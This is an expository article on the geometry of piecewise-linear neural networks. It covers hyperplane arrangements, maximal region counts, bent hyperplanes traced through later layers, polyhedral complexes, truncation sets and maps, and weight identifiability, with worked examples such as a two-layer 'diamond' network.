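# Linear Regions and Hyperplane Arrangements in Piecewise-Linear Neural Networks

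## Piecewise-linear networks and the hyperplanes of one layer

A piecewise-linear neural network computes a function made of flat pieces. On each piece the output is an affine function of the input, meaning a constant plus a fixed multiple of each input number, as in y = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 5. Where two pieces meet, the output stays continuous but its slope changes. Most of these networks are piecewise linear because they use a simple function called the ReLU, which replaced the smooth curves of earlier networks after about 2010. Because the pieces have straight edges, they can be described exactly using the theory of hyperplane arrangements, which studies how straight cuts divide a space. A single layer of neurons produces such an arrangement, while deeper layers add boundaries that bend.

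### Layers, weights and training

A neural network turns one list of numbers, the input, into another, the output. In an image classifier, the input might hold the brightness of each pixel and the output a score for each class. The network computes its output in layers. All the neurons in a layer receive the same list of numbers, and their results become the input of the next layer. Layers before the final one are called hidden layers.

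Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a matching weight, adds up the products and then adds another number, its bias. For input x, weights w and bias b, this gives the neuron's pre-activation z = w·x + b, where w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … . The neuron then applies a fixed function, the activation function, to z and passes the result on. Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues (2023) point out in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* that a network without a nonlinear activation reduces to a single affine function, however many layers it has.

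Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones on a set of examples with known answers. Accuracy is the proportion of examples that the network classifies correctly. Training uses the loss because it changes smoothly with the weights, while accuracy changes in jumps. Lowering the loss usually raises accuracy too, but *Stability of Accuracy for the Training of DNNs* (Shmalo, 2022) gives a small counterexample in which accuracy on the training examples dropped from 48% to 38% over 25 epochs (passes through the data) while the loss went down. Generalisation is good performance on examples outside the training set, and it is usually estimated on a separate test set held back from training. A network that does well on the training set and badly on the test set has overfitted.

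### Three activations and their common boundary

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, returns the larger of 0 and z. Huchette and colleagues trace it to work by Hahnloser and colleagues in 2000 and its first use in neural networks to Nair and Hinton in 2010. Leaky ReLU returns z when z is positive and εz otherwise, where ε is a small fixed number. The absolute value returns z without its sign. The graph of each function consists of two straight lines that meet at z = 0, so a neuron with any of these activations switches from one affine function to another exactly where

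w·x + b = 0.

The inputs that satisfy this equation form a hyperplane, a flat set with one dimension less than the space around it, such as a point on a line, a line in a plane, or a plane in three-dimensional space. If all the weights are zero, there is no hyperplane and the neuron's output is constant. *Batch Normalization Explained* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2022) treats the three activations together for this reason. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) notes more generally that any activation with irregular behaviour at zero gives the same hyperplanes.

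A neuron with two inputs, weights (3, 4) and bias −10 has as its boundary the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10, which passes through (2, 1). The point (4, 2) lies on the positive side, with pre-activation 12 + 8 − 10 = 10, and the origin lies on the negative side, with pre-activation −10.

| Activation | Output at (4, 2) | Output at the origin | Effect on the negative side |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10 | 0 | flattens it to zero |
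| Leaky ReLU, ε = 0.1 | 10 | −1 | shrinks it to a tenth |
| Absolute value | 10 | 10 | reflects it onto positive values |

On the positive side of the line, the three neurons give the same output. On the negative side, ReLU outputs 0 for every input, while leaky ReLU outputs a scaled-down copy of the pre-activation. The absolute value keeps the pre-activation's full magnitude but loses its sign, so the origin and its mirror image across the line, (2.4, 3.2), both produce 10. A layer of two absolute-value neurons with pre-activations x₁ and x₂ maps all four quadrants of the plane onto one, which Montúfar and colleagues describe as folding.

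The hyperplane is perpendicular to the weight vector w, and changing the bias shifts it along w. The distance from an input to the hyperplane is the absolute value of the pre-activation divided by the length of w. Here w has length √(3² + 4²) = 5 and the pre-activation at the origin has absolute value 10, so the origin lies 10/5 = 2 from the line. Doubling both the weights and the bias doubles every pre-activation but doesn't move the line.

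### The arrangement of a layer

A layer of m neurons defines up to m hyperplanes in its input space. A hyperplane arrangement is a finite set of hyperplanes together with the pieces they cut the space into. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) calls these pieces tiles and associates each hyperplane with one neuron at the output of the layer.

A layer with two inputs and three neurons is enough to see how this works. Let the pre-activations be

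z₁ = x₁, z₂ = x₂, z₃ = x₁ + x₂ − 1.

The layer's boundaries are the two coordinate axes and the line through (1, 0) and (0, 1). They divide the plane into seven regions, of which one is a triangle and six are unbounded.

An input's activation pattern is the list of signs of its pre-activations. At (3, −1) the pre-activations are 3, −1 and 1, so the pattern is (+, −, +). The inputs that share a pattern form an activation region. The region of (+, −, +) consists of the points with x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 and x₁ + x₂ > 1, and the triangle is the region of (+, +, −). Three signs allow eight patterns, but the plane has only seven regions. The pattern (−, −, +) never occurs because two negative numbers cannot add up to more than 1. Inputs on a boundary have a zero in place of a sign and belong to no region.

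Every activation region is convex, meaning that the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. This is because each sign confines the input to one side of a hyperplane, and a segment with both ends on one side stays on that side. The patterns of two regions that share a wall differ only in the sign for the hyperplane containing that wall. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, use these patterns to work out how regions fit together, starting from a picture much like the one above, with three first-layer neurons and seven regions. They cite a 1991 result by Fukuda and colleagues that the regions of an arrangement in d dimensions have on average at most 2d neighbours. In the example, each of the three lines is divided into three segments, which gives nine walls. Each wall borders two regions, so the average number of neighbours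 is 18/7, or about 2.6, compared with a limit of 4.

### One affine function on each region

Write the weights of the layer as a matrix W, a table with one row for each neuron, and the biases as a list b. Then Wx + b is the list of all pre-activations. Applying ReLU to that list amounts to multiplying each entry by 1 if it is positive and by 0 if it is not. A diagonal matrix, written diag(…), does precisely this: it multiplies each entry of a list by a number of its own. The output of the layer is therefore

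D(Wx + b), with D = diag(1, 0, 1) for the pattern (+, −, +).

Pascanu, Montúfar and Bengio (2013), in *On the number of response regions of deep feedforward networks*, write a whole network with one hidden layer in this form. The matrix D depends on the input only through its activation pattern, so D is constant inside a region and the layer computes the affine function (DW)x + Db there. In the region with activation pattern (+, −, +), the example layer computes (x₁, 0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), which equals (3, 0, 1) at (3, −1).

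For the absolute value, the entries of D are 1 and −1. The same region has D = diag(1, −1, 1), so the layer computes (x₁, −x₂, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and its output at (3, −1) is (3, 1, 1). For leaky ReLU, ε replaces the zeros in ReLU's D. *ReLU Networks as Random Functions* (2025) extends the rule to every continuous piecewise-linear activation by setting each diagonal entry to the activation's slope at the corresponding pre-activation. The slopes alone may not identify the region if the activation has the same slope on two separate intervals. The hard tanh, for example, is flat both below −1 and above 1, so regions that are far apart can have the same diagonal matrix.

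Goujon, Etemadi and Unser (2024) note in *On the number of regions of piecewise linear neural networks* that the term "linear region" has several mathematical definitions. Here it means a largest connected set of inputs on which the network is one affine function, and such a set may combine several activation regions. For example, a network might have two ReLU neurons with pre-activations z and −z, and a final layer that subtracts the second output from the first. The result is z − 0 = z for positive z and 0 − (−z) = z for negative z, so the network has two activation regions but only one linear region. Such cancellation needs finely tuned weights. Pascanu and colleagues show that the final layer preserves every change of slope unless its weights are orthogonal to one of the differences in slope between neighbouring regions. The cancellation does not occur in the hidden layer's own outputs,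 because neighbouring regions have different matrices D.

### The largest possible number of regions

The number of pieces into which m hyperplanes divide a d-dimensional space depends on how they are arranged, and it is largest when they are in general position. This means that any k of them, for k up to d, meet in a flat set of dimension d − k, and that no point lies on more than d of them. For lines in a plane, the condition is that no two are parallel and no three pass through one point. Goujon and colleagues explain that the position is called "general" because randomly generated hyperplanes satisfy the condition almost surely.

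Let R(m, d) be the number of regions of m hyperplanes in general position in d dimensions, and suppose we add one more hyperplane H. Each old region that H crosses splits in two and the others are unchanged, so the number of regions increases by the number of old regions that H crosses. The old hyperplanes cut H into pieces, and each piece lies in exactly one old region. Two different pieces cannot lie in the same old region, because that region is convex and meets H in a single connected set. The increase therefore equals the number of pieces of H. Stanley, in *Properties of the intersection poset and graphical arrangements*, proves this step for arbitrary arrangements.

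Now H is a space of dimension d − 1, and the m old hyperplanes leave m traces on it, each a hyperplane of H and all of them in general position there. This gives the recurrence

R(m + 1, d) = R(m, d) + R(m, d − 1).

It starts from R(0, d) = 1, since no cuts leave one piece, and R(m, 0) = 1, since a single point has no room for a cut. The solution is a sum of binomial coefficients,

R(m, d) = C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

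where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j things out of m and is zero when j exceeds m. To see that the sum obeys the recurrence, pair each term C(m, j) of R(m, d) with the term C(m, j − 1) of R(m, d − 1). By Pascal's rule each pair adds up to C(m + 1, j), and these, together with the unpaired C(m, 0) = 1, make up R(m + 1, d).

Hyperplanes that are not in general position cannot produce more regions than this. Some of them may not intersect H, and others may intersect it in the same place, so each step adds at most as many regions as the recurrence allows. Montúfar and colleagues state that an arrangement attains the maximum if and only if it is in general position.

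Lines in a plane illustrate the argument. An empty plane is one region, one line makes two, and a second line makes four. A third line meets the other two in two points, which divide it into three pieces. Each piece splits a region in two, so the count rises to 4 + 3 = 7, which matches the formula's 1 + 3 + 3. A fourth line meets the other three in three points and is divided into four pieces, so the count rises to 7 + 4 = 11, or 1 + 4 + 6.

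| Hyperplanes m | On a line (d = 1) | In a plane (d = 2) | In space (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 11 | 15 |
| 5 | 6 | 16 | 26 |
| 6 | 7 | 22 | 42 |

Each entry is the sum of the one above it and the one above and to the left.

Jakob Steiner studied arrangements of lines in 1826, and Takai, Sannai and Cordonnier credit the bound to Schläfli in *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020). Thomas Zaslavsky's 1975 theorem, which Stanley ranks as perhaps the first major theorem of the subject, gives the number of regions for every arrangement, in general position or not. Pascanu and colleagues applied the bound to networks, where it is the largest number of linear regions for a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons.

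The maximum number of regions depends strongly on the number of inputs. When m ≤ d, the sum contains every binomial coefficient and equals 2ᵐ, so every possible pattern occurs somewhere. A layer of 100 neurons with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28 × 28 image of a handwritten digit, can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ regions, about 10³⁰. With two inputs, the same layer has at most 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 regions.

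### Parallel hyperplanes and common points

The adding-a-line argument also gives the exact count for lines in special position in the plane. Each new line adds one region, plus one for every distinct point where it meets earlier lines. A point where k lines cross contributes k − 1 regions, one for each line through it after the first, so the number of regions is 1 + m plus the sum of these contributions. In an example of Stanley's, four lines of which two are parallel have five crossings instead of six and make 10 regions. If three of the lines also pass through one point, the crossings contribute 2 + 1 + 1, and the count falls to 9. If all m lines are parallel, they make m + 1 regions, and if they all pass through one point, they make 2m.

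Parallel boundaries appear whenever the activation has more than one kink. The hard tanh has kinks at −1 and 1, so each neuron contributes two parallel hyperplanes. With two inputs, three such neurons give six lines. Six lines in general position would make 22 regions, but the lines in each parallel pair never cross, so there are three fewer crossings and only 19 regions. This matches the general bound of Goujon and colleagues for activations with several pieces.

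A layer without biases always forms a central arrangement, meaning that its hyperplanes share a common point, because every boundary w·x = 0 contains the origin. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Basic definitions, the intersection poset and the characteristic polynomial* describes the cone, a construction that turns an arrangement of m − 1 hyperplanes in d − 1 dimensions into a central arrangement of m hyperplanes in d dimensions with exactly twice as many regions. A central arrangement can therefore have up to 2R(m − 1, d − 1) regions. With 100 neurons and two inputs, the maximum is 200 regions without biases and 5,051 with them.

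Batch normalisation, a common step in modern networks, has the same effect. It subtracts from each neuron's weighted sum the average of that sum over a batch of training examples. The average of w·x over the batch equals w·x̄, where x̄ is the average input, so each boundary becomes w·x = w·x̄ and passes through x̄. Balestriero and Baraniuk prove that the arrangement is then central. (Their analysis sets a further learned shift to zero, which made a negligible difference in experiments.) Batch normalisation therefore lowers the layer's maximal number of regions, but it also moves the boundaries to where the data lie, a benefit that a count over the whole input space does not measure.

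The design of layers with shared weights keeps their hyperplanes out of general position. A convolutional layer, the standard type for images, applies the same small filters at each position of the input. Suppose the input has three numbers and the layer has three filters, each covering two neighbouring numbers. The filters fit at two positions, which gives six neurons, and six planes in general position would make 42 regions. But the three planes at the first position involve only x₁ and x₂, so they are all parallel to the x₃ axis and share no common point. The same happens at the second position with x₂ and x₃. Each of the two missing triple points reduces the count by one, which leaves 40 regions. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2020) derive an exact formula for one convolutional layer in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Convolutional Neural Networks*, and it also gives 40. They find that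 in larger layers the exact number is much smaller than the general bound. Takai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for layers that treat their inputs as an unordered set. Each boundary in these layers involves one coordinate and the sum of all coordinates, so with three or more inputs the hyperplanes cannot be in general position.

The simplest way for a layer to have fewer hyperplanes than neurons is for two neurons to have proportional weights and biases, since they then share one hyperplane. This is why a lemma in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (2026) gives "at most n hyperplanes" for n hidden ReLU neurons, rather than exactly n.

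### What researchers use this geometry for

The oldest use of linear regions is to measure what a network can express. More regions allow a closer fit to a curved function, and the possible number grows much faster with depth than with width. Pascanu and colleagues treat the count as an upper bound on flexibility, since the affine pieces share weights and cannot vary independently. Generalisation is a separate question, and researchers have tried to predict a trained network's errors from the regions around its training data. Accuracy can also fall during training while the loss decreases. Shmalo studies conditions on the data under which accuracy, once high, stays high, and these concern how the data lie in slabs between parallel hyperplanes. Regions are also used to study robustness, which concerns whether a small change to an input can alter the prediction. Within one region the network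 is affine and the check is ordinary algebra, so the difficulty lies in the boundaries that the change might cross. Gaines and Bi point to work that encodes the active and inactive states of ReLU neurons as integer variables, so that an optimisation program can search all the regions the change could reach.

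## Tracing the boundaries of later layers back to the input

A first-layer neuron switches at a hyperplane in the input space. A second-layer neuron switches at a hyperplane in the space of first-layer outputs. Tracing that hyperplane back through the first layer gives the set of inputs at which the neuron switches, which usually has corners.

### The procedure

Write F_i for the first i layers, including their activations, so that F_i(x) is the list of numbers that layer i passes on for the input x. A neuron in layer i + 1 with weights w and bias b has the pre-activation

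z(x) = w·F_i(x) + b.

In the output space of layer i, the neuron switches at the hyperplane H of points y with w·y + b = 0. In the input space, it switches at the preimage F_i⁻¹(H), the set of all inputs that F_i maps to a point of H. This set is defined even if F_i has no inverse.

On each activation region R of the first i layers, F_i is affine, say F_i(x) = Ax + c. The condition z(x) = 0 then becomes an ordinary linear equation,

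(wA)·x + (w·c + b) = 0,

in which wA holds the slopes of the pre-activation on R. This gives a layer-by-layer procedure:

1. Find the regions of the first i layers, and the matrix A and list c for each region.
2. Solve the equation above for each region and each neuron of layer i + 1.
3. Throw away any part of the solution that lies outside the region, since the equation holds only inside it.
4. Cut each region along the pieces that remain. This yields the regions of the first i + 1 layers, and the next layer can begin.

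Grigsby and Lindsey (2020), in *On Transversality of Bent Hyperplane Arrangements and the Topological Expressiveness*, call the set F_i⁻¹(H) a bent hyperplane and credit the idea to Hanin and Rolnick. For consistency, they use the same name for the first layer's hyperplanes, which do not bend. They leave out the final layer because no activation follows it, so it creates no change of slope.

A bent hyperplane can look unlike a hyperplane. If the first layer takes absolute values and a second-layer neuron has the pre-activation |x₁| − 1, its boundary is the two parallel lines x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1. Other boundaries form closed loops, and some are empty.

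### Why the bends lie on earlier boundaries

Inside a region of the first i layers, the boundary of a neuron in layer i + 1 is the solution set of a single linear equation, so it is flat. It can bend only where A changes, at the walls between regions, which are parts of the boundaries of neurons in earlier layers. Neurons in the same layer do not feed into one another, so their boundaries cross without bending each other.

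The size of the bend follows from continuity. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the slopes of the pre-activation on the two sides of a wall, and let n be a vector perpendicular to the wall. The two affine functions agree everywhere on the wall, so their difference is zero there, and its slopes must be a multiple of n:

g⁺ − g⁻ = γn.

*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) uses this relation to show that, for almost all weights, a later boundary bends wherever it crosses an earlier one. If γ is not zero, g⁺ and g⁻ can point along the same line only when both are perpendicular to the wall, in which case the boundary is parallel to the wall and never crosses it.

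Suppose a first-layer neuron with weights v creates a wall, and a second-layer neuron gives that first-layer neuron weight u. The jump g⁺ − g⁻ is 2uv for the absolute value, uv for ReLU and (1 − ε)uv for leaky ReLU. If u = 0, the second-layer neuron's boundary crosses the wall in a straight line.

### The diamond network

The following network has two inputs and two hidden layers of two neurons each, all with absolute-value activations. The first layer has pre-activations x₁ and x₂, so its outputs are y₁ = |x₁| and y₂ = |x₂|. The second layer has pre-activations

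s = y₁ + y₂ − 1 and t = y₁ − y₂.

The first layer's boundaries are the two coordinate axes, and its regions are the four quadrants. Substituting the layer's outputs into s and t gives one pair of affine functions for each quadrant.

| Quadrant | (y₁, y₂) | s | t |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | (−x₁, x₂) | −x₁ + x₂ − 1 | −x₁ − x₂ |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | (−x₁, −x₂) | −x₁ − x₂ − 1 | −x₁ + x₂ |
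| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | (x₁, −x₂) | x₁ − x₂ − 1 | x₁ + x₂ |

In the first quadrant, s = 0 is the segment from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The other quadrants contain mirror images of this segment, and the four segments form a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). At (1, 0), where the boundary turns through a right angle, the slopes of s change from (1, 1) above the x₁ axis to (1, −1) below it. The difference is (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the axis, as the relation requires.

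The equation t = 0 gives one ray from the origin in each quadrant, halfway between the axes. The four rays form the diagonals x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = −x₁, so the boundary of this single neuron consists of two complete lines.

The axes and diagonals divide the plane into eight sectors, and the diamond cuts each sector into an inner and an outer part, which makes 16 activation regions. Each of the 16 possible sign patterns for the four neurons occurs in exactly one region. Four neurons in a single layer would make at most 11 regions, because their boundaries would be four lines.

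The extra regions come from folding. The first layer maps all four quadrants onto the quadrant where y₁ and y₂ are positive, and the lines s = 0 and t = 0, which cross at (½, ½), divide it into four pieces. Each piece has four preimages, one in each quadrant of the input space. For example, the inputs (0.9, 0.4) and (−0.9, 0.4) both give (y₁, y₂) = (0.9, 0.4), s = 0.3 and t = 0.5. Their patterns differ only in the sign of x₁.

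### The same weights with ReLU and leaky ReLU

ReLU replaces negative values by zero instead of reflecting them, so three of the four quadrants lose information.

| Quadrant | (y₁, y₂) | s | t | Pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | (x₁, x₂) | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ − x₂ | 4 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | (0, x₂) | x₂ − 1 | −x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | (x₁, 0) | x₁ − 1 | x₁ | 2 |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | (0, 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |

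The total is 9. The boundary of s is now an open curve that follows the line x₂ = 1 from the left to (0, 1), runs diagonally to (1, 0), and then goes straight down along x₁ = 1. The boundary of t contains the diagonal ray in the first quadrant. It also contains the whole quadrant where both inputs are negative, because both first-layer neurons output zero there and t has no bias.

Leaky ReLU with ε = 0.1 gives 10 regions. It never sends two different values to the same output, so the regions in the input space correspond one-to-one to the regions that the lines y₁ = 0, y₂ = 0, s = 0 and t = 0 make in the first layer's output space. Three of those lines pass through the origin, so they make 10 regions instead of the 11 that four lines in general position would make. The boundary of t is the straight line x₂ = x₁ because the first layer scales both coordinates by the same factor in the negative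 quadrant. The boundary of s turns by about 39° at (0, 1) and at (1, 0), compared with 45° for ReLU.

Step 3 of the procedure matters here. For x₁ < 0 and x₂ > 0, the leaky network has s = 0.1x₁ + x₂ − 1 and t = 0.1x₁ − x₂. Both are zero only at (5, 0.5), which lies outside this quadrant, so the two boundaries do not cross inside it.

### The polyhedral complex, and what "generic" and "transversal" exclude

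A polyhedral complex is a finite collection of flat-sided cells of every dimension. In the plane, these are polygons (some unbounded), edges and corner points. Every face of a cell is also in the collection, and any two cells that touch meet along a common face. Grigsby and Lindsey build such a complex for a network by starting with the first layer's arrangement and subdividing its cells with the hyperplanes of each later layer, pulled back to the input. They call the result the canonical polyhedral complex and prove that the network is affine on each of its cells.

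The complex of the diamond network has 16 polygons, 24 edges and 9 corner points. The corner points are the origin, the four corners of the diamond and the midpoints of its four sides, where the diagonals cross them. For any such division of the plane, the number of corner points minus the number of edges plus the number of polygons is 1, which gives a quick way to check a hand count. For the diamond network, 9 − 24 + 16 = 1. The ReLU version has 4 corner points, 12 edges and 9 polygons, and 4 − 12 + 9 = 1.

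Grigsby and Lindsey use two conditions to exclude awkward networks. A network is generic if the hyperplanes of each layer are in general position within that layer's input space. The diamond network is generic, since each of its layers has two lines that cross at one point. A network is transversal if no neuron's pre-activation is zero throughout a cell formed by the earlier layers. Corner points count as cells, so a later boundary may not pass through a corner point of the earlier complex. The diamond network is not transversal because t = 0 at the origin, where the axes cross. The ReLU version violates the condition more seriously, since t is zero on an entire quadrant.

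In a transversal network, the bent hyperplanes are exactly the walls of the complex, and each activation region together with its boundary is one full-dimensional cell. Without transversality, the activation regions and full-dimensional cells may not match. Grigsby and Lindsey define activation regions as the connected pieces that remain after removing every bent hyperplane. In the ReLU version of the diamond network, the bent hyperplanes contain the whole negative quadrant, so removing them leaves 8 activation regions, although the complex has 9 full-dimensional cells.

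Grigsby and Lindsey prove that almost all choices of weights and biases give a generic, transversal network. One reason is that a pre-activation is constant on only finitely many cells, so only finitely many values of the neuron's bias can make it zero on one of them. For the diamond network, changing t to y₁ − y₂ − 0.1 is enough to achieve this. With absolute values, the boundary of t becomes two V-shaped curves with tips at (0.1, 0) and (−0.1, 0), and the count stays at 16. With ReLU, the boundary becomes a single bent line that runs diagonally through the first quadrant to (0.1, 0) and then straight down, and the count rises from 9 to 10.

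"Almost all" refers to weights and biases that can vary freely. In a ReLU network without biases, every later pre-activation is zero wherever the whole previous layer is off, whatever the weights. For these networks, Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) prove in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* that for almost all weights, the set of activation patterns on the full-dimensional cells stays the same under any sufficiently small change in the weights.

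### Computing the complex from its corner points

The list of activation patterns that occur in a network does not always determine how its regions fit together. Masden (2022), in *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions*, proves that two networks can have the same list but different complexes. Finkel and colleagues find the same for networks without biases that have three inputs and two hidden layers, the first with four neurons and the second with one. They also show that the list does determine the complex for networks with one hidden layer and no biases.

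Masden's method avoids the problem by finding the corner points first and recording the sign of each neuron at each point, with 0 for a neuron whose boundary contains the point. With n inputs, a corner point is the solution of n linear equations. For each region of the earlier layers, the algorithm combines at least one boundary of the new layer with earlier boundaries that meet in a face of the region. It then solves the equations and keeps the solution only if the signs of the earlier neurons there are consistent with the region.

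For the diamond network, the signs of x₁, x₂, s and t at the corner point (1, 0) are (+, 0, 0, +). Replacing each zero with + or − gives the patterns of the four regions that meet there. Masden proves that the signs at the corner points determine the whole complex in this way if the network is supertransversal, a condition that is stricter than transversality but holds for almost all networks. Among other things, it requires every corner point of a network with two inputs to have exactly two zeros among its signs.

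The diamond network's sign vector at the origin is (0, 0, −, 0). Replacing each of the three zeros with + or − gives eight patterns. With absolute values, all eight occur around the origin, so the recipe happens to work, but in the ReLU version only five cells meet there.

The method is robust to rounding errors because the equations solved to find a corner point also identify which neurons are zero there, so a computed value such as 10⁻¹⁵ never has to be classified as zero or nonzero. For networks with random initial weights, the running time is polynomial in the number of neurons but exponential in the number of inputs, which limits the method to problems with few inputs.

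### Truncation sets

Shmalo reaches much the same boundaries by a slightly different route, for use in a condition on training data that keeps accuracy from falling. The construction starts from a layer's outputs after the activation, not from its hyperplanes. For a network with n inputs and absolute-value activations, it has four steps:

1. In the output space of layer i, take the coordinate planes P₁, P₂ and so on, where P_w is the set of points whose w-th coordinate is zero.
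2. Find the preimage F_i⁻¹(P_w) of each plane in the input space.
3. Keep only the preimages of dimension n − 1, and call the collection B_i.
4. Repeat this for every layer and let B, the truncation set of the network, be the union of all the B_i.

In the diamond network, P₁ for the first layer is the line y₁ = 0, and its preimage is the line x₁ = 0. Similarly, the preimage of P₂ is the line x₂ = 0, so B₁ consists of the two axes. The second layer outputs |s| and |t|, so the preimages of its coordinate planes are the diamond and the pair of diagonals. All four sets have dimension 1, which equals n − 1 because the network has two inputs, and together they form B.

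These are the bent hyperplanes, because |z| is zero exactly when z is zero. The argument also works for leaky ReLU with a nonzero ε, since εz is zero only when z is. Shmalo's F_i includes layer i's own activation, so B_i contains the boundaries of layer i. The procedure at the start of this section uses F_i to trace the hyperplanes of layer i + 1 back to the input, so applying it to layer i − 1 gives the same sets as B_i.

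The construction fails for ReLU. A ReLU neuron outputs zero whenever its pre-activation is zero or negative, so the preimage of P₁ in the first layer is the half-plane x₁ ≤ 0. The dimension rule excludes this half-plane because it has dimension 2. The same happens for x₂, s and t, so the truncation set of the ReLU version is empty even though its slope changes along several lines. Using the coordinate planes of the pre-activations instead would fix the definition.

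Shmalo's results for the absolute value extend only to piecewise-linear activations with finitely many critical points in any bounded interval. This excludes ReLU, which is flat on a half-line. If an activation has kinks away from zero, the extension replaces the coordinate plane with a plane at each kink.

The dimension rule can exclude a preimage even when the activation is the absolute value. Suppose the first layer outputs |x₁| and |x₁ − 1|, and a second-layer neuron has pre-activation |x₁| − |x₁ − 1| − 1. This is zero for every x₁ ≥ 1, so the preimage is a half-plane and the rule drops it. Nothing is lost here, because the line x₁ = 1 already belongs to B₁. In general, though, the rule would also drop any lower-dimensional part of the same neuron's boundary that lies elsewhere.

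Grillo and Montúfar handle such cases by leaving out only the regions on which the pre-activation is constant. For t in the ReLU version of the diamond network, their Y consists of the diagonal ray and the two negative half-axes, while Grigsby and Lindsey's consists of the ray and the whole negative quadrant.

### Truncation maps

Despite the name, a truncation map is a different object. It is a function that moves points of the input space, whereas a truncation set is a collection of boundaries. Chen (2025), in *Derivation of Effective Gradient Flow Equations and Dynamical Truncation of Training Data*, defines the truncation map of a layer with an invertible weight matrix W as

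τ(x) = a⁻¹(σ(a(x))), with a(x) = Wx + b,

where σ applies ReLU to each entry. The map carries an input forward to the layer's pre-activations, applies ReLU and carries the result back to the input space.

If a first layer applies s and t directly to the input, its pre-activations are x₁ + x₂ − 1 and x₁ − x₂.

| Input | Pre-activations | After ReLU | τ(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (2, 0) |
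| (1, 2) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| (0, 0.5) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |

An input with two positive pre-activations stays where it is. If both are negative, the input moves to (0.5, 0.5), where the two boundaries cross. If only one is negative, the input moves onto that neuron's boundary. Ewald (2025), in *Explicit Neural Network Classifiers for Non-Separable Data*, describes this map with two cones that share a tip. The map leaves one cone fixed, collapses the opposite cone to the tip and projects all other points onto the surface of the fixed cone. Applying the map twice has the same effect as applying it once.

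For later layers, a(x) uses the product of all the weight matrices up to that layer and the matching accumulated bias. The network then becomes a chain of truncation maps on the input space followed by a single affine map. Each layer's truncation map has flat walls because its a(x) is affine on the whole input space. In this view, a later neuron's boundary bends because the earlier maps move the inputs before they reach its flat wall.

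The simplest form of this description requires that no layer be wider than the one before it. Ewald extends it to a wider first layer by adding zero coordinates to the input. For example, data in the plane may have one class inside a triangle and the other outside it, and a straight line may not separate them. Ewald adds a third coordinate and places the tip of a cone off the plane so that the cone cuts the plane in exactly that triangle. Three neurons can then collapse the inner class to a single point, and a flat boundary separates that point from the outer class. Chen uses the maps to follow training. Under strong simplifying assumptions, including equal layer widths and well-separated clusters of data, a cluster that starts mostly inside the collapsing cone moves entirely into it in finite time and shrinks to a point.

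### Recovering the weights from the boundaries

The bent hyperplanes depend on the weights, so one can ask whether the weights can be recovered from the function that the network computes. They can never be recovered uniquely, because reordering the neurons of a hidden layer does not change the function, and neither does multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. A network's parameters (its weights and biases) are identifiable if these two changes produce all the other parameters that give the same function.

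Grillo and Montúfar prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a nonempty open set of identifiable parameters, meaning that these parameters stay identifiable after any small enough change. Earlier results required hidden layers at least as wide as the input, or layers that never grow wider with depth. The theorem also shows that the maximum number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter the function, over all parameter settings, is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons. A network with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons and one output has 6 + 6 + 3 = 15 parameters and 4 hidden neurons, so the maximum is 11.

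The proof relies on changes in slope that can be observed in the function itself. With one hidden layer, crossing a neuron's hyperplane changes the slope of the output by the neuron's outgoing weight times the length of its incoming weight vector, and this change is the same everywhere along the hyperplane. For example, a neuron with incoming weights (3, 4) and outgoing weight 2 changes the slope by 2 × 5 = 10. Multiplying the incoming weights by ten and dividing the outgoing weight by ten still gives 10, so the scale of the weights cannot be determined from the function.

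In networks with more layers, we can use the bends to infer the order of the neurons. Where two boundaries from different layers cross, the earlier one continues straight and the later one bends. At the point (1, 0) in the ReLU version of the diamond network, the x₁ axis continues straight while the boundary of s bends, so the neuron that makes the axis must come before s. At (½, ½) the boundaries of s and t both continue straight, so we can't infer their order from this crossing. Grillo and Montúfar collect all such comparisons in a graph. Any other network that computes the same function must order its neurons consistently with this graph, as long as its parameters are generic.

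Their definition of "generic" is stricter than Grigsby and Lindsey's because it also forbids boundaries that pass through earlier corner points and requires certain matrix products to have the largest possible rank. It therefore excludes the diamond network with ReLU, which is used here only to show the local picture.

If every neuron of a later layer is off in some area, the output is constant there, and the boundaries of earlier neurons in that area don't appear in the function. The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures, not parameter settings. Grillo and Montúfar construct an open set of parameters for which no smaller network computes the same function, but a continuous family of genuinely different parameters does. Removing redundant neurons is therefore not enough to make a network identifiable.

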